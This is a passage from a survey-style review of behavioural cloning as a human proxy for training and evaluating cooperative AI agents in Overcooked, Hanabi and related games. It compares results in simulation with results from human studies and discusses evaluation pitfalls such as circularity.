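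The two agents with adversarial training were the most successful. They predicted people's held-out movements less well than the two without it, so choosing agents by prediction loss would have meant rejecting both. The agents ranked in the same order of success when people gave the instructions live, and the best one succeeded 59 per cent of the time.

One likely reason is that adversarial training gives an agent practice in situations its own actions create, and a held-out test doesn't cover those situations. Another may be that people in the playroom, like the cooks who mostly stood still, did nothing at most time steps, so an average over all steps depends little on the few moments when a person picks up the right toy.

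The judges assessed whether the agent had done as asked, not whether it had behaved like a person. Success and human likeness probably go together here, because people nearly always succeeded and the plain clone usually failed. In chess, by contrast, a clone may have to play worse to become more like the people it imitates. The experiment also partly answers a question left open by the *Overcooked* research, where adversarial imitation seemed to offer no advantage over cloning. Adding adversarial imitation to cloning helped in the playroom, but in a simpler task an agent trained by adversarial imitation without cloning learned nothing.

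Besides measuring how well the agent predicted recorded actions, the group wrote six scripted tasks, such as lifting a named object, in which the agent acted and a program checked the result. Results on these tasks agreed with the human judges' assessments more closely than prediction loss did, and nobody had to watch the agent.

### Centaur and its critics

Maia and the Hanabi clones each learn a single game, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to predict human behaviour across much of experimental psychology. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, on Psych-101, a collection of experiments they had written out as text. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the collection contains more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, from gambling tasks to moral dilemmas.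 Centaur is a clone in the sense used here because it was trained on these recorded choices.

Centaur predicts people's recorded choices very well. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, acknowledges that the model outperformed existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Those cognitive models are much more specialised, so the result is strong evidence that one network can capture regularities across many tasks.

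*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it specifies no mechanism by which people reach their choices. The paper adds that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people had produced it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing people's behaviour means sharing their mental processes.

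A researcher who only wants a stand-in for people may not need a theory of the mind, but a model that has captured only the regularities in its data gives no particular reason to trust it in a new kind of situation. A more immediate problem arises when the model moves from prediction to closed-loop simulation. Centaur predicts a person's tenth choice from the nine that the person really made, but when it simulates a person, the earlier choices in its input are all its own.

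*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests Centaur in a closed loop. Each simulation starts with only the instructions and the first item, then adds the model's own choice and the resulting feedback to the text at every step. The paper compares the overall pattern of simulated behaviour with that of real participants. As its title indicates, it concludes that Centaur is not yet the equivalent for the mind of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins.

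An imperfect clone can still be useful if researchers check its results with people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), language-model agents designed experiments and developed theories about choice from Centaur's responses. Each experiment used 25 simulated participants, who made about 96 choices each. The paper compares the theories with ten experiments on real people and reports that theories from simulated data can generalise to them. This is safer than replacing people with Centaur, because a theory that fits only Centaur will fail the comparison with real people. Language models that simulate the users of an AI assistant raise similar questions over whole conversations.

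### How much an average can guarantee

A high average score is good evidence that a clone has learned what people do in common situations. Let $\bar{d}$ be the average total variation distance between the clone's probabilities and people's, over the recorded situations. If one kind of situation makes up a share $w$ of the recordings, the average distance there is at most

$$\frac{\bar{d}}{w}$$

With an average error of 2 per cent overall, the clone can be off by at most 4 per cent in situations that make up half of the recordings. But it can be completely wrong in situations that make up 2 per cent of the recordings or less. The rare Hanabi conventions are that uncommon, and an unusual way of handling a partner's mistake would be too.

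Accuracy doesn't measure this distance, but the cross-entropy loss comes closer. Let $L$ be the clone's average loss and $L_{\min}$ the loss of a model that knows people's true probabilities given the same inputs. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$\bar{d} \le \sqrt{\frac{L - L_{\min}}{2}}$$

To guarantee an average distance of at most 1 per cent in this way, the clone's loss must be within 0.0002 of the lowest possible. Even that distance would allow a gap of up to 80 points in the earlier *Overcooked* example. Researchers also rarely know $L_{\min}$, so they can't tell how much of a loss such as 0.86 in Hanabi comes from the clone's errors and how much from variation between people's choices.

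Chess data can partly solve this problem. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg predicted how often people would blunder in positions that hundreds of people had faced. The same kind of data could show how closely a clone's probabilities match the proportions of people who chose each move, but only for common positions.

Researchers can learn more about a clone that has to act by reporting its accuracy separately for different kinds of situation and comparing the quality of its moves with people's, as Dziwniel and Lu did. These checks still cover only recorded situations. A researcher has to let the clone play to find out what it does after a mistake that no recorded player made.

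## Simulation experiments with clones as partners and judges

Carroll and colleagues used clones both as training partners and as human proxies in their simulation experiments. Many later researchers kept this design, and some reused the same recordings.

### Training with and without a clone

Carroll and colleagues gave the clones a hand-made description of the kitchen because they had so few recordings. Each clone was a small network with two layers of 64 units. The agents they trained received complete maps of the kitchen, whereas the clones' description gives, for instance, the position of the nearest onion but not how many others there are.

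In the first three kitchens, most of the clones scored about as well as an average human when they played with copies of themselves. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so the human proxy was a poor substitute for people in those kitchens even before it was paired with other agents.

The researchers then paired the proxy with five kinds of partner for games of 400 time steps:

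- A self-play agent.
- A population agent, from a group of three that trained with one another. From time to time, an altered copy of the best agent replaced the worst.
- The best response to the training clone.
- The training clone itself, with no further training.
- A "gold standard" agent, which had trained with the proxy itself and so knew exactly whom it would meet.

The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the plain clone. The best response to the training clone scored higher than both and came closer to the gold standard.

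Even the gold-standard agent scored less with the proxy than two self-play agents scored together, because the proxy's mistakes limit what any partner can achieve. These mistakes explain only part of the self-play agent's drop in score, and poor coordination explains the rest. The gap between the best response and the gold standard is the score lost by training with a slightly wrong model of the partner, and this loss is probably larger with a real person.

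Carroll and colleagues also watched the games and offered tentative explanations. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. A self-play agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used whichever pot suited the situation. In Coordination Ring, the clone-trained agent kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to collect soup, but tended to follow its partner's choice of route when carrying onions.

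In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to play properly and let the clone earn the points. The researchers therefore began with self-play and introduced the clone gradually.

Clones behave more randomly than self-play agents, so an agent that trains with one meets a wider range of situations. The clone-trained agent may have succeeded because it learned to cope with this variety, not because the clone imitated people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population training is also supposed to make agents more robust, and it failed. But a population of three agents with identical network designs may not offer much variety. A stronger check would be to train an agent with partners that are as erratic as the clone but don't imitate anyone.

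### A planner that got stuck

The researchers also doubted this explanation because of their results with planning. A planner computes each move from the current situation, so unfamiliar situations shouldn't make it perform worse. Their first planner calculated the best joint plan for both cooks, took one step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. It scored better with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did with theirs, but far worse with the proxy. Much of the drop seemed to occur because the planner assumed an efficient partner, while the proxy was much slower.

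A second planner searched for the best plan given a model of its partner. When this model was the proxy, the planner coordinated with the proxy much better. When the model was the training clone, the planner and the proxy often got stuck and earned little or nothing.

The cause was that Carroll and colleagues made every clone always choose its most probable action, to keep the search manageable. Suppose the planner and the proxy meet in a narrow passage. The training clone would step aside, so the planner walks forward, but the proxy walks forward too. Neither moves, so they face the same situation at the next step and repeat the same actions until the game ends. If the proxy had a 10 per cent chance of stepping aside at each step, the blockage would last only ten steps on average.

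This is the worst case from the quadratic bound, in which a single error spoils the rest of the run. The result shows that a small difference between two clones of similar people can ruin a plan that relies on one of them. It doesn't show that planning with a clone is hopeless, because the loops depended on both partners being perfectly predictable. The researchers also tested planning in only two kitchens and over 100 time steps, multiplying the scores by four to compare them with the other results.

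### Weaknesses that the average score hides

An agent can earn a good average score and still do something absurd in an unusual situation. Knott and colleagues first looked for such failures by having agents play with people, but people differed so much that the study would have needed a huge number of participants. They then turned to unit testing, a software engineering practice in which programmers check a program on specific cases with known right answers.

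They wrote ten kinds of test, in three groups:

- Tests of unusual situations, such as a finished soup left on a counter, or an agent holding an object it doesn't need. The right response is roughly the same with any partner.
- Tests of how the agent treats its partner. For example, the agent may be blocking a cook who insists on delivering a soup, and should get out of the way.
- Tests of memory. The partner has stopped playing or acts at random, which the agent can discover only by watching for a while. It should then take over the partner's jobs.

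Knott and colleagues used only cases where the right response would be obvious to a person with time to think. They designed four new kitchens, recorded 28 to 31 games between people in each, and trained agents with several kinds of partner. Some partners were clones, and others were what the researchers called "theory of mind" models, hand-written models of a cook who picks a task and then a route, with adjustable settings for things like planning ahead and giving way.

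For comparison, they measured each agent's average reward with 20 judges, ten of them clones trained on separate recordings and ten hand-written models.

| Change to the training | Effect on the tests | Effect on average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start games from situations in the human recordings | Usually better | None with cloned partners, lower with hand-written ones |
| Twenty clones instead of one | Better | Higher |
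| Twenty hand-written models instead of one | Mostly none or worse | Mostly none or lower |
| One hand-written model instead of one clone | Better in unusual situations | Almost none |
| Ten clones and ten hand-written models instead of twenty clones | About the same overall | Higher |

On average reward alone, starting from recorded situations would have appeared to bring no benefit, and the mixed group of partners would have appeared better than the clones alone. The tests, however, showed no general improvement from the mixed group. Knott and colleagues suggest that the mixed group did better on reward because the judges were the same kind of mixture. But the gain came entirely from one kitchen, so it may partly reflect something particular to that kitchen.

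Using 20 clones helped even though they all learned from the same recordings and differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A likely explanation is that an agent with 20 partners can't rely on a quirk that only one of them has. It can still exploit any mistake they all share.

None of the trained agents scored above 65 per cent on the tests. Higher scores were possible, since a hand-written model set to maximum ability scored between 75 and 95 per cent in each group.

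Knott and colleagues also ran the tests on the partners. The clones were the best performers among those trained for each kitchen, and the hand-written models used the settings that best fitted the human recordings.

| | Clones | Hand-written models |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual situations | 21% | 81% |
| Treatment of the partner | 45% | 74% |
| Memory | 29% | 53% |
| Average reward with the judges | 71.8 | 77.7 |

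The hand-written models earned only 8 per cent more reward than the clones but passed almost four times as many tests of unusual situations. The researchers didn't give the tests to people, who might have failed some under time pressure, but people seem very unlikely to miss four out of five answers chosen for being obvious. The clones probably behave unlike people in these situations, so an agent that trains with them gets misleading practice.

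Agents trained with hand-written models generally did worse than agents trained with clones, even though the hand-written models behaved more sensibly in strange situations. Knott and colleagues suspect that the hand-written models varied so much that learning to play with all of them was too hard.

### Clones that stand still

Another problem comes from the original recordings. Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, report that 58 per cent of the human actions in them are "do nothing", and suspect that the game moved too quickly for people to choose an action at every time step. Knott and colleagues found similarly frequent pauses in their own recordings. When they fitted their hand-written model to people's play, the estimated probability of pausing at any time step was about 0.6.

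Pausing is therefore part of how people play at this speed, and a good clone should reproduce it. But a person pauses for a moment and then acts, while a clone with no memory can't track how long it has been waiting. If it is very likely to stand still in a certain situation, and standing still doesn't change the situation, it will probably stand still again. Mahlau and colleagues observed that the trained clones stay in one place most of the time.

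Carroll and colleagues freed stuck clones by making them take a random action once they had stayed put for more than three time steps. They report that, as far as they could tell, this rule had no important side effects. But a soup takes 20 time steps to cook, so a cook who stays put for more than three may simply be waiting for it.

The developers of PECAN, a later training method, kept this rule and also removed standing still from the clone's options. Mahlau and colleagues did the same. The effect on the clone's behaviour is large. A player who does nothing 58 per cent of the time takes about

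$$400 \times 0.42 = 168$$

other actions in a 400-step game. Without the option of standing still, the clone must take 400. The first version of the clone may be idler than the people it copies, and the second is certainly busier.

The game itself has changed too. In newer versions of the software, a cook can start cooking before the pot contains all its ingredients, which produces a worthless soup. Earlier versions didn't allow this mistake, which made them much easier. Mahlau and colleagues say it is hard to tell which version other researchers used.

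Comparing scores with "a human proxy" in Counter Circuit across papers is therefore unreliable, because the proxies may have learned from different parts of the recordings, follow different rules for getting unstuck, and play different versions of the game. A researcher can still compare several agents with one proxy in one experiment.

Mahlau and colleagues' agent, Albatross, uses no human recordings. During a game it estimates how rational its partner is, and it relies less on partners who seem weak. In the paper's main *Overcooked* result, Albatross beat PECAN by 37.6 per cent on average across the five kitchens, with a clone as the partner. The researchers copied PECAN's setup, which makes the comparison fairer. But the clone in that setup can never choose to wait, so the figure doesn't show how large the advantage would be with people, who wait most of the time.

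Mahlau and colleagues released their clones with a fixed version of the game, so that others can check the result using the same judge. They also paired Albatross with scripted partners, such as a cook who leaves dishes all over the kitchen. Albatross had the highest average score in five of six such pairings, though some of its leads were small. The scripts aren't realistic models of people, but they don't share the clones' faults, so they provide a separate check on whether an agent can adapt.

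### Stronger proxies for Hanabi

Dizdarević and colleagues wanted to give researchers a common judge for Hanabi. They keep their proxies on their own server. Other researchers register an experiment in advance and then get a single run of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the judge. Most of the recordings used to build the proxies are also private. Dizdarević and colleagues released only 3,079 of about 148,000 games, nearly a third of which had three players.

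Even with this much data, plain clones were too weak to be judges. The three-player clones scored zero in about 70 per cent of their games with copies of themselves. Such a judge would often end the game through its own mistakes, however good its partner was. If a clone lost all the team's lives in one game out of six regardless of its partner, a partner that scored a perfect 25 in the other five would still average less than 21.

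Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained the clones further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone's choices. They made two proxies for each number of players.

| Proxy | Average score as a plain clone | Average score after self-play | Zero-score games before | Zero-score games after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, first | 19.6 | 22.55 | 11.42% | 0.10% |
| Two players, second | 19.0 | 22.97 | 17.70% | 0.04% |
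| Three players, first | 5.2 | 20.88 | 75.82% | 0.34% |
| Three players, second | 7.3 | 21.21 | 66.02% | 0.20% |

People in the full collection averaged 23.09 points with two players and 22.94 with three, so the refined proxies play almost as well as the people they represent. A proxy could score well without playing like a person, so the researchers also checked in four ways whether the proxies were humanlike.

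The first test paired the proxies with the original clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies, so the proxies evidently could still interpret many of its actions. As a control, the researchers repeated the self-play, starting from the same clone but without the penalty. The resulting agent averaged only 6.93 points with two proxies. This suggests that the penalty preserved the conventions, although the control agent was also a poor player overall, averaging 3.99 points with copies of itself.

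The second check tested how well the models predicted human moves in unseen games. The refined proxies predicted 63 per cent of moves in two-player games and 44 per cent in three-player games, compared with 67 and 51 per cent for the plain clones. The proxies therefore played more reliably than the clones but somewhat less like people.

Third, the researchers compared two summary statistics. One is how much a player knows about the cards they play, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two players it was 0.44 in the human games and 0.43 and 0.44 for the two proxies. The other is how often players give a hint when they have a token available. People did so on 47 per cent of these turns and the proxies on 45 and 48 per cent. These figures are very close, but an agent could give hints as often as people do and mean something different by them.

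The researchers went through one game move by move. The proxies followed the community's written conventions in 58 of 66 moves (88 per cent), and most of their mistakes came from confusing one convention with another, as a person might.

Each check compares the proxies with the same community's games or conventions, or with clones of that community's players. Together, the checks are good evidence that the proxies use the community's common conventions. They are much weaker evidence about rare conventions, and a clone of the small public dataset failed on those in the convention tests.

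### When the trainer and the judge learn from the same games

The same paper contains a clear example of circular evaluation. Dizdarević and colleagues trained one best response with a clone built from the small public dataset and another with a clone built from the full collection, then tested both with proxies that were also built from the full collection.

| Agent | Average with two players | Average with three players |
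|---|---|---|
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |
| Best response to a clone of the full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Off-belief learning, with no human data | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone of the small dataset | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Regularised self-play from a clone of the small dataset | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Plain clone of the small dataset | 2.12 | 3.31 |

In the two-player game, the agent trained with the full collection did almost as well with the proxies as the proxies did themselves. More data may have produced a better model of people and therefore a better partner for them. Alternatively, the training clone and the judges may share the same mistakes because they learned from the same games. Both explanations predict a high score with the proxies, and only games with people could distinguish between them. The researchers treat this agent as a reference point,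 not as an ordinary entry in their competition.

Splitting the recordings between the two clones, as Carroll and colleagues did, removes only part of this problem. To see why, let $\pi$ be the agent, $\hat{\pi}_B$ the proxy and $\pi_H$ the person. Let $\bar{\pi}$ be the policy that cloning would produce from unlimited recordings of the same kind, with the same inputs and the same training method. The proxy's error in judging the agent then has two parts:

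$$J(\pi, \hat{\pi}_B) - J(\pi, \pi_H) = \underbrace{J(\pi, \hat{\pi}_B) - J(\pi, \bar{\pi})}_{\text{limited data}} + \underbrace{J(\pi, \bar{\pi}) - J(\pi, \pi_H)}_{\text{shared faults}}$$

The first part of the error depends on which games happened to end up in the proxy's half of the data. The training clone has the same kind of error, but from different games. If the agent has learned to exploit a chance pattern in the training clone's half, its score will usually fall with the proxy, so the split gives some protection against this.

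The second part, which is the same for both clones, includes everything the 64 inputs leave out and everything people do differently with an AI partner. Suppose an agent scores 150 points with its training clone, 140 with the proxy and 110 with people. Testing with the separate proxy reveals 10 points of the 40-point drop, and the other 30 appear only with people.

Collecting more recordings of the same kind reduces the first part but not the second. With unlimited data, the training clone and the proxy would be identical, so the agent trained with the clone would match the gold standard in simulation even if people behaved quite differently. When Carroll and colleagues replaced the proxy with real people, the clone-trained agent was still the best overall, but its advantage was smaller.

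Circularity matters less when none of the agents has trained with a clone, because none of them has had a chance to adapt to a clone's mistakes. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, a recent example, trains agents with other AI agents in many computer-generated kitchens and then tests them in the five original ones. Carroll and colleagues had suggested an experiment like this in 2019, because they thought self-play might work better if an agent had to learn general habits instead of the best routine for one kitchen. The new agent scored higher with human proxies than agents that had trained in only one kitchen. But none of the agents it was compared with had trained with a clone, so the experiment doesn't show whether human data is needed.

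Its human proxies are still clones trained on the 2019 recordings, with two layers of 64 units. Each one learned from five games, or three in Forced Coordination, so it represents at most ten people. Even with a judge that no agent has trained with, the wrong agent can score highest if those few players had unusual habits, or if the clone's typical faults suit one agent better than another. The same method also came first with the experiment's 73 human participants, who played in two of the five kitchens. Agreement about the winner is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement about the size of each agent's lead, or about how people and proxies behave during the game.

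## Experiments with human partners

An agent's score with a behavioural clone is used to predict how well the agent will do with people. Several research groups have tested such predictions by pairing their agents with human players. Some of the agents that did best with people had also scored best with the clones, but others had not, and in one study the agent ranked first with the clones was not the best partner for people.

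### The first test of a clone-trained agent

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned each person one kind of partner for all their games: a self-play agent, an agent from the population of three, or the agent trained with a clone. Everyone played in all five kitchens, and each game lasted about a minute.

The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens, and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, gave F(2,224) = 6.49. If the agents were equally good, chance would produce differences this large less than one time in a hundred. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, people scored higher with the clone-trained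 agent than pairs of people did.

The agent that did best with the proxy therefore also did best with people, but its lead was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people made up for the other agents' faults by adapting to them, which the proxy couldn't do. The lead may also have differed partly because the two sets of results came from slightly different agents. After the human study, the researchers improved the training settings and updated the simulation results, but they didn't repeat the study with people.

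The result also depends on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games in which the person did nothing, the recording was too short, or the person refused to cooperate. Many participants mainly watched the AI or got in its way. The researchers think these people, who knew their partner was an AI, were trying to find where it would fail. With the uncooperative games included, the clone-trained agent was still significantly better than the population agent, but its lead over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Leaving these games out is reasonable in a study of cooperation, but they also show people doing things with an AI that they had little reason to do with another person.

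The differences between kitchens fit the idea that a better clone produces a better partner. The trained agent beat both alternatives in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, where the clones were good, but had no clear advantage in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor. Carroll and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, and five kitchens are too few to test it.

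### Varied partners without human data

An agent trained with a clone meets a partner that is both humanlike and erratic, and either property could explain its success. Strouse and colleagues tested whether variety would be enough by itself. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, uses no human recordings:

1. Train 32 self-play agents separately, each from a different random start. Because they never meet, some may learn to pass on the left and others on the right.
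2. Save copies of each agent, called checkpoints, as it learns. Keep three of them: the untrained agent, the one that earns about half the final score, and the finished one. This gives 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.
3. Freeze all 96 and train a new agent with a randomly chosen partner in each game.

If $\pi_i$ is partner number $i$ and $J$ is the expected score, the new agent learns the policy

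$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96} J(\pi, \pi_i)$$

No single routine works with every partner, and the partners can't adjust. The agent has a memory, so it can learn to recognise what its partner is doing and adapt.

Including unfinished checkpoints in training greatly improved the agent's performance. An agent trained with all three versions made 10.6 deliveries per game with a human proxy, against 4.7 for an agent trained only with the finished versions. With untrained partners, which act more or less at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. An agent trained only with experts apparently doesn't learn what to do when its partner doesn't help.

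The Fictitious Co-Play agent also did better than a clone-trained agent when each played with the proxy, even though the clone-trained agent had practised with a very similar clone and should have had the advantage.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each played 20 one-minute games with different agents, earned 10 cents for every soup delivered, and said after every second game which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 in each comparison). The clone-trained agent again beat self-play, so these three agents ranked in the same order with people as with the proxy.

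People's preferences were less clear-cut. They preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the clone-trained one, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). They also preferred the clone-trained agent to one from a population of 32 agents trained together (p = 0.003), although the two did not differ significantly in deliveries. People found the clone-trained agent more pleasant to play with for some reason that the score didn't capture.

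The recorded games suggest why Fictitious Co-Play worked. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, probably because it got stuck less often. One participant noticed that some partners would go round them, while others stayed stuck until the participant moved.

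This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without human data, but weaker evidence against training with clones. The clone-trained agent had trained with only one clone, which had learned from fewer recordings than Carroll and colleagues' clones. Training with 20 clones instead of one had already helped in simulation, and Strouse and colleagues suggest testing that with people.

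### Generating new partners from human data

Researchers can also get varied partners from the human recordings. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a model of human play that can produce a different partner for every game. It describes each partner with a latent variable $z$, a list of 16 numbers that nobody labels in advance. The numbers may come to represent skill, speed or a preferred route.

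GAMMA has two networks. An encoder reads a recorded game $\tau$ and estimates which values of $z$ describe the player. A decoder then predicts each action from $z$ and from $h_t$, the player's experience of the game so far. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \ln p(a_t \mid z, h_t)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary behavioural cloning with $z$ as an extra input. The second is a penalty that keeps the encoder's estimates, $q$, close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw of $z$ usually produces a sensible player. $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

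To train an agent, the researchers draw a new $z$ before each game and keep it until the game ends. The same remedy stops a clone from changing direction at random in Coordination Ring. Values of $z$ between those of two recorded players can also produce a partner with a style between theirs.

Recordings of human games are scarce, so Liang and colleagues trained the strongest version of GAMMA first on games between artificial agents and then adjusted it using human games. They also calculated the average $z$ of the human games and drew new partners from near that average, so the agent spent less time practising with partners unlike any person.

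Eighty people recruited through Prolific played one-minute games with nine agents. The games used Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, in which the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the pot. The table gives average scores with people for six of the agents. The maximum entropy population consists of partners that earn a bonus for behaving differently from one another. CoMeDi searches for partners whose habits are incompatible.

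| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Maximum entropy population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| One clone | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, human games only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA, artificial and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

In the harder kitchen, the clone-trained agent was the best of the four earlier methods. It scored more than twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues had found. One reason may be that Liang and colleagues used 8 self-play agents for Fictitious Co-Play instead of 32. But when Strouse and colleagues tried 8 agents, deliveries with the proxy fell only from 10.6 to 9.1.

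The second recipe may matter more, because even separately trained self-play agents can all settle on one kind of soup. The CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes, and people did badly with the agent that trained with it. Recordings of people contain the strategies those people chose, so they may become more useful as the number of reasonable strategies grows.

The best version of GAMMA had the highest average score in both kitchens. Its lead over the clone-trained agent was large in Counter Circuit but not significant in the harder kitchen (p = 0.426). Liang and colleagues claim improvements of 60 and 43 per cent over the most competitive earlier methods, but their table of scores shows leads of about 20 and 9 per cent. GAMMA trained on human games alone scored higher than the plain clone in one kitchen and lower in the other, so a more flexible model didn't reliably make up for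 a shortage of data.

### When clones misjudge the agents

Liang and colleagues used a held-out clone to compare agents that had trained without human data, but did not rely on it for agents that had trained with clones. They argue that such agents can easily exploit a clone used for evaluation and get scores that don't reflect how well they would perform with people.

Their additional results support this. With a held-out clone as the partner in Counter Circuit, the best version of GAMMA learned faster than the clone-trained agent, but its final score was no higher. With human partners, it scored 70 per cent more than the clone-trained agent, an advantage that testing only with the clone would have missed.

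Clones can also misjudge agents that have never trained with one, as happened in a study of people's preferences. Most training methods assume that a partner wants to score points, but a person may simply like making tomato soup. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, therefore gave their training partners hidden preferences. Each partner has its own reward,

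$$R_w = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k$$

where $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ has just happened and $w_k$ is how much the partner likes or dislikes it. Placing an onion in a pot, for instance, might be worth 10, 0 or −10. The researchers draw the weights at random and train each partner on its private reward, alongside a second agent that wants the game's ordinary points. They then keep the 18 partners that differ most in what they do, add 18 from a maximum entropy population, and train the final agent with all 36. They call the method Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP).

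Any fixed way of playing, however odd, can be explained by some hidden reward, but the proof of this doesn't cover people who change how they play in response to their partner.

The human study had 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with four agents for as long as they liked and ranked them. Each then played 24 games, trying to score as highly as possible. The study tests clones as a way to evaluate agents, but not as training partners, because none of the agents had trained with a clone. The table shows average scores in Counter Circuit over both starting positions. The clones are the ones that Carroll and colleagues released.

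| Agent | With clones | With people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 107.0 | 156.6 |
| Maximum entropy population | 110.0 | 135.7 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 94.3 | 123.0 |
| Trajectory diversity, another population method | 56.9 | 108.8 |

HSP and the maximum entropy agent scored about the same with the clones, but HSP was ahead by roughly one soup per game with people. The difference came from passing onions across the middle counter, which HSP did with people more often than the other agents did.

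Yu, Gao and colleagues looked for the cause in the clones' games by measuring the share of onions each player put in the pots and the share of soups each player delivered. Human players varied widely, from those who mostly cooked to those who mostly delivered, and the clones covered only part of that range. Scores with a simple scripted cook that kept putting onions on the middle counter predicted the human result much better. With this partner, HSP scored about 148 and the maximum entropy agent about 111.

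The opposite error occurred in Asymmetric Advantages, where HSP had a small lead when paired with the clones but none when paired with people. The researchers suggest that all four agents had reached the highest possible score there.

### People who work out what the AI is doing

The clearest reversal comes from a different game, designed to test whether people try to guess their partner's intentions. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) placed a person and an AI on an eight-by-eight grid. Each could reach either of two goals, a star or a triangle, and the team earned points only if both reached the same shape without colliding. They couldn't talk, but each could see where the other was going.

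The researchers first trained a clone on the moves of 152 people playing 30 games each, about 136,000 decisions in all. It predicted 79 per cent of the moves of people it hadn't learned from, against 45 per cent for a model that assumed everyone took the shortest path. They then built a second human model that also watches its partner. If $g$ is a possible goal and $\lambda(g)$ is how likely it seemed at the start, the model's belief after $t$ moves is

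$$B(g \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t, a_t) \;\propto\; \lambda(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

The clone supplies $\pi$, the probability of each move for a player with a given goal. Suppose the star and the triangle seem equally likely to be the AI's goal, and the AI makes a move that has probability 0.6 if its goal is the star and 0.3 if it is the triangle. The probability that its goal is the star rises to two thirds, and a second move with the same probabilities raises it to 0.8.

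An agent trained with this second model can learn to make its intentions obvious. In the researchers' example, a fire needs both a hydrant and an extinguisher, and each player can fetch one of them. If the AI's model predicts that the person will take the nearer tool whatever the AI does, the AI's best option is to fetch the other, and the job takes 12 steps. The job takes 9 steps if the AI heads for the hydrant immediately and the person responds by fetching the extinguisher.

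People find it hard to infer an ordinary agent's goal from a few moves. In a separate experiment with 300 people, participants who watched four to eight moves guessed such an agent's goal correctly only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. They were right more than 70 per cent of the time when the agent had been trained to make its goal easy to recognise.

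In simulation, each agent did well with the kind of partner it had trained with. When the partner was a clone, the clone-trained agent averaged 0.633 points per game and the belief-aware agent averaged 0.576, which ranked fourth out of five. When the partner was the model that infers intentions, the clone-trained agent averaged 0.657 and the belief-aware agent 0.768. Simulation alone couldn't show which agent was preferable, because that depended on which partner model behaved more like people.

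Yu, Kasumba and colleagues then divided 400 people among the five agents, for 30 games each. The belief-aware agent did best, significantly outperforming the clone-trained one (p < 0.0001). The clone-trained agent beat the self-play agent but was not significantly better than Fictitious Co-Play.

The clone had far more data than the *Overcooked* clones and predicted individual moves well, so a shortage of recordings is unlikely to have caused its mistake. The recorded players had been told which goal to aim for, so they had little need to interpret their partner's moves, and the clone had little chance to learn how people do so. Participants in the final experiment were not told which goal to aim for.

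### How people adapt

People also learn an agent's habits as they play. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents always took the same route after picking up a soup, even if a person was standing in the way. People noticed this and kept out of the way. The clone-trained agent could not learn that people adapt like this, because the clone it trained with never did.

A person's adaptation can hide a difference between agents. Suppose an agent and its partner play two cooks who meet 20 times in a game, and a stubborn agent always passes on the left. A clone that picks a side at random will bump into it 10 times on average. A person who picks at random for the first four meetings and then learns the pattern will bump into it only twice on average. If a more flexible agent has two collisions with either partner, it will look much better than the stubborn agent when tested with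 the clone, but no better when tested with the person.

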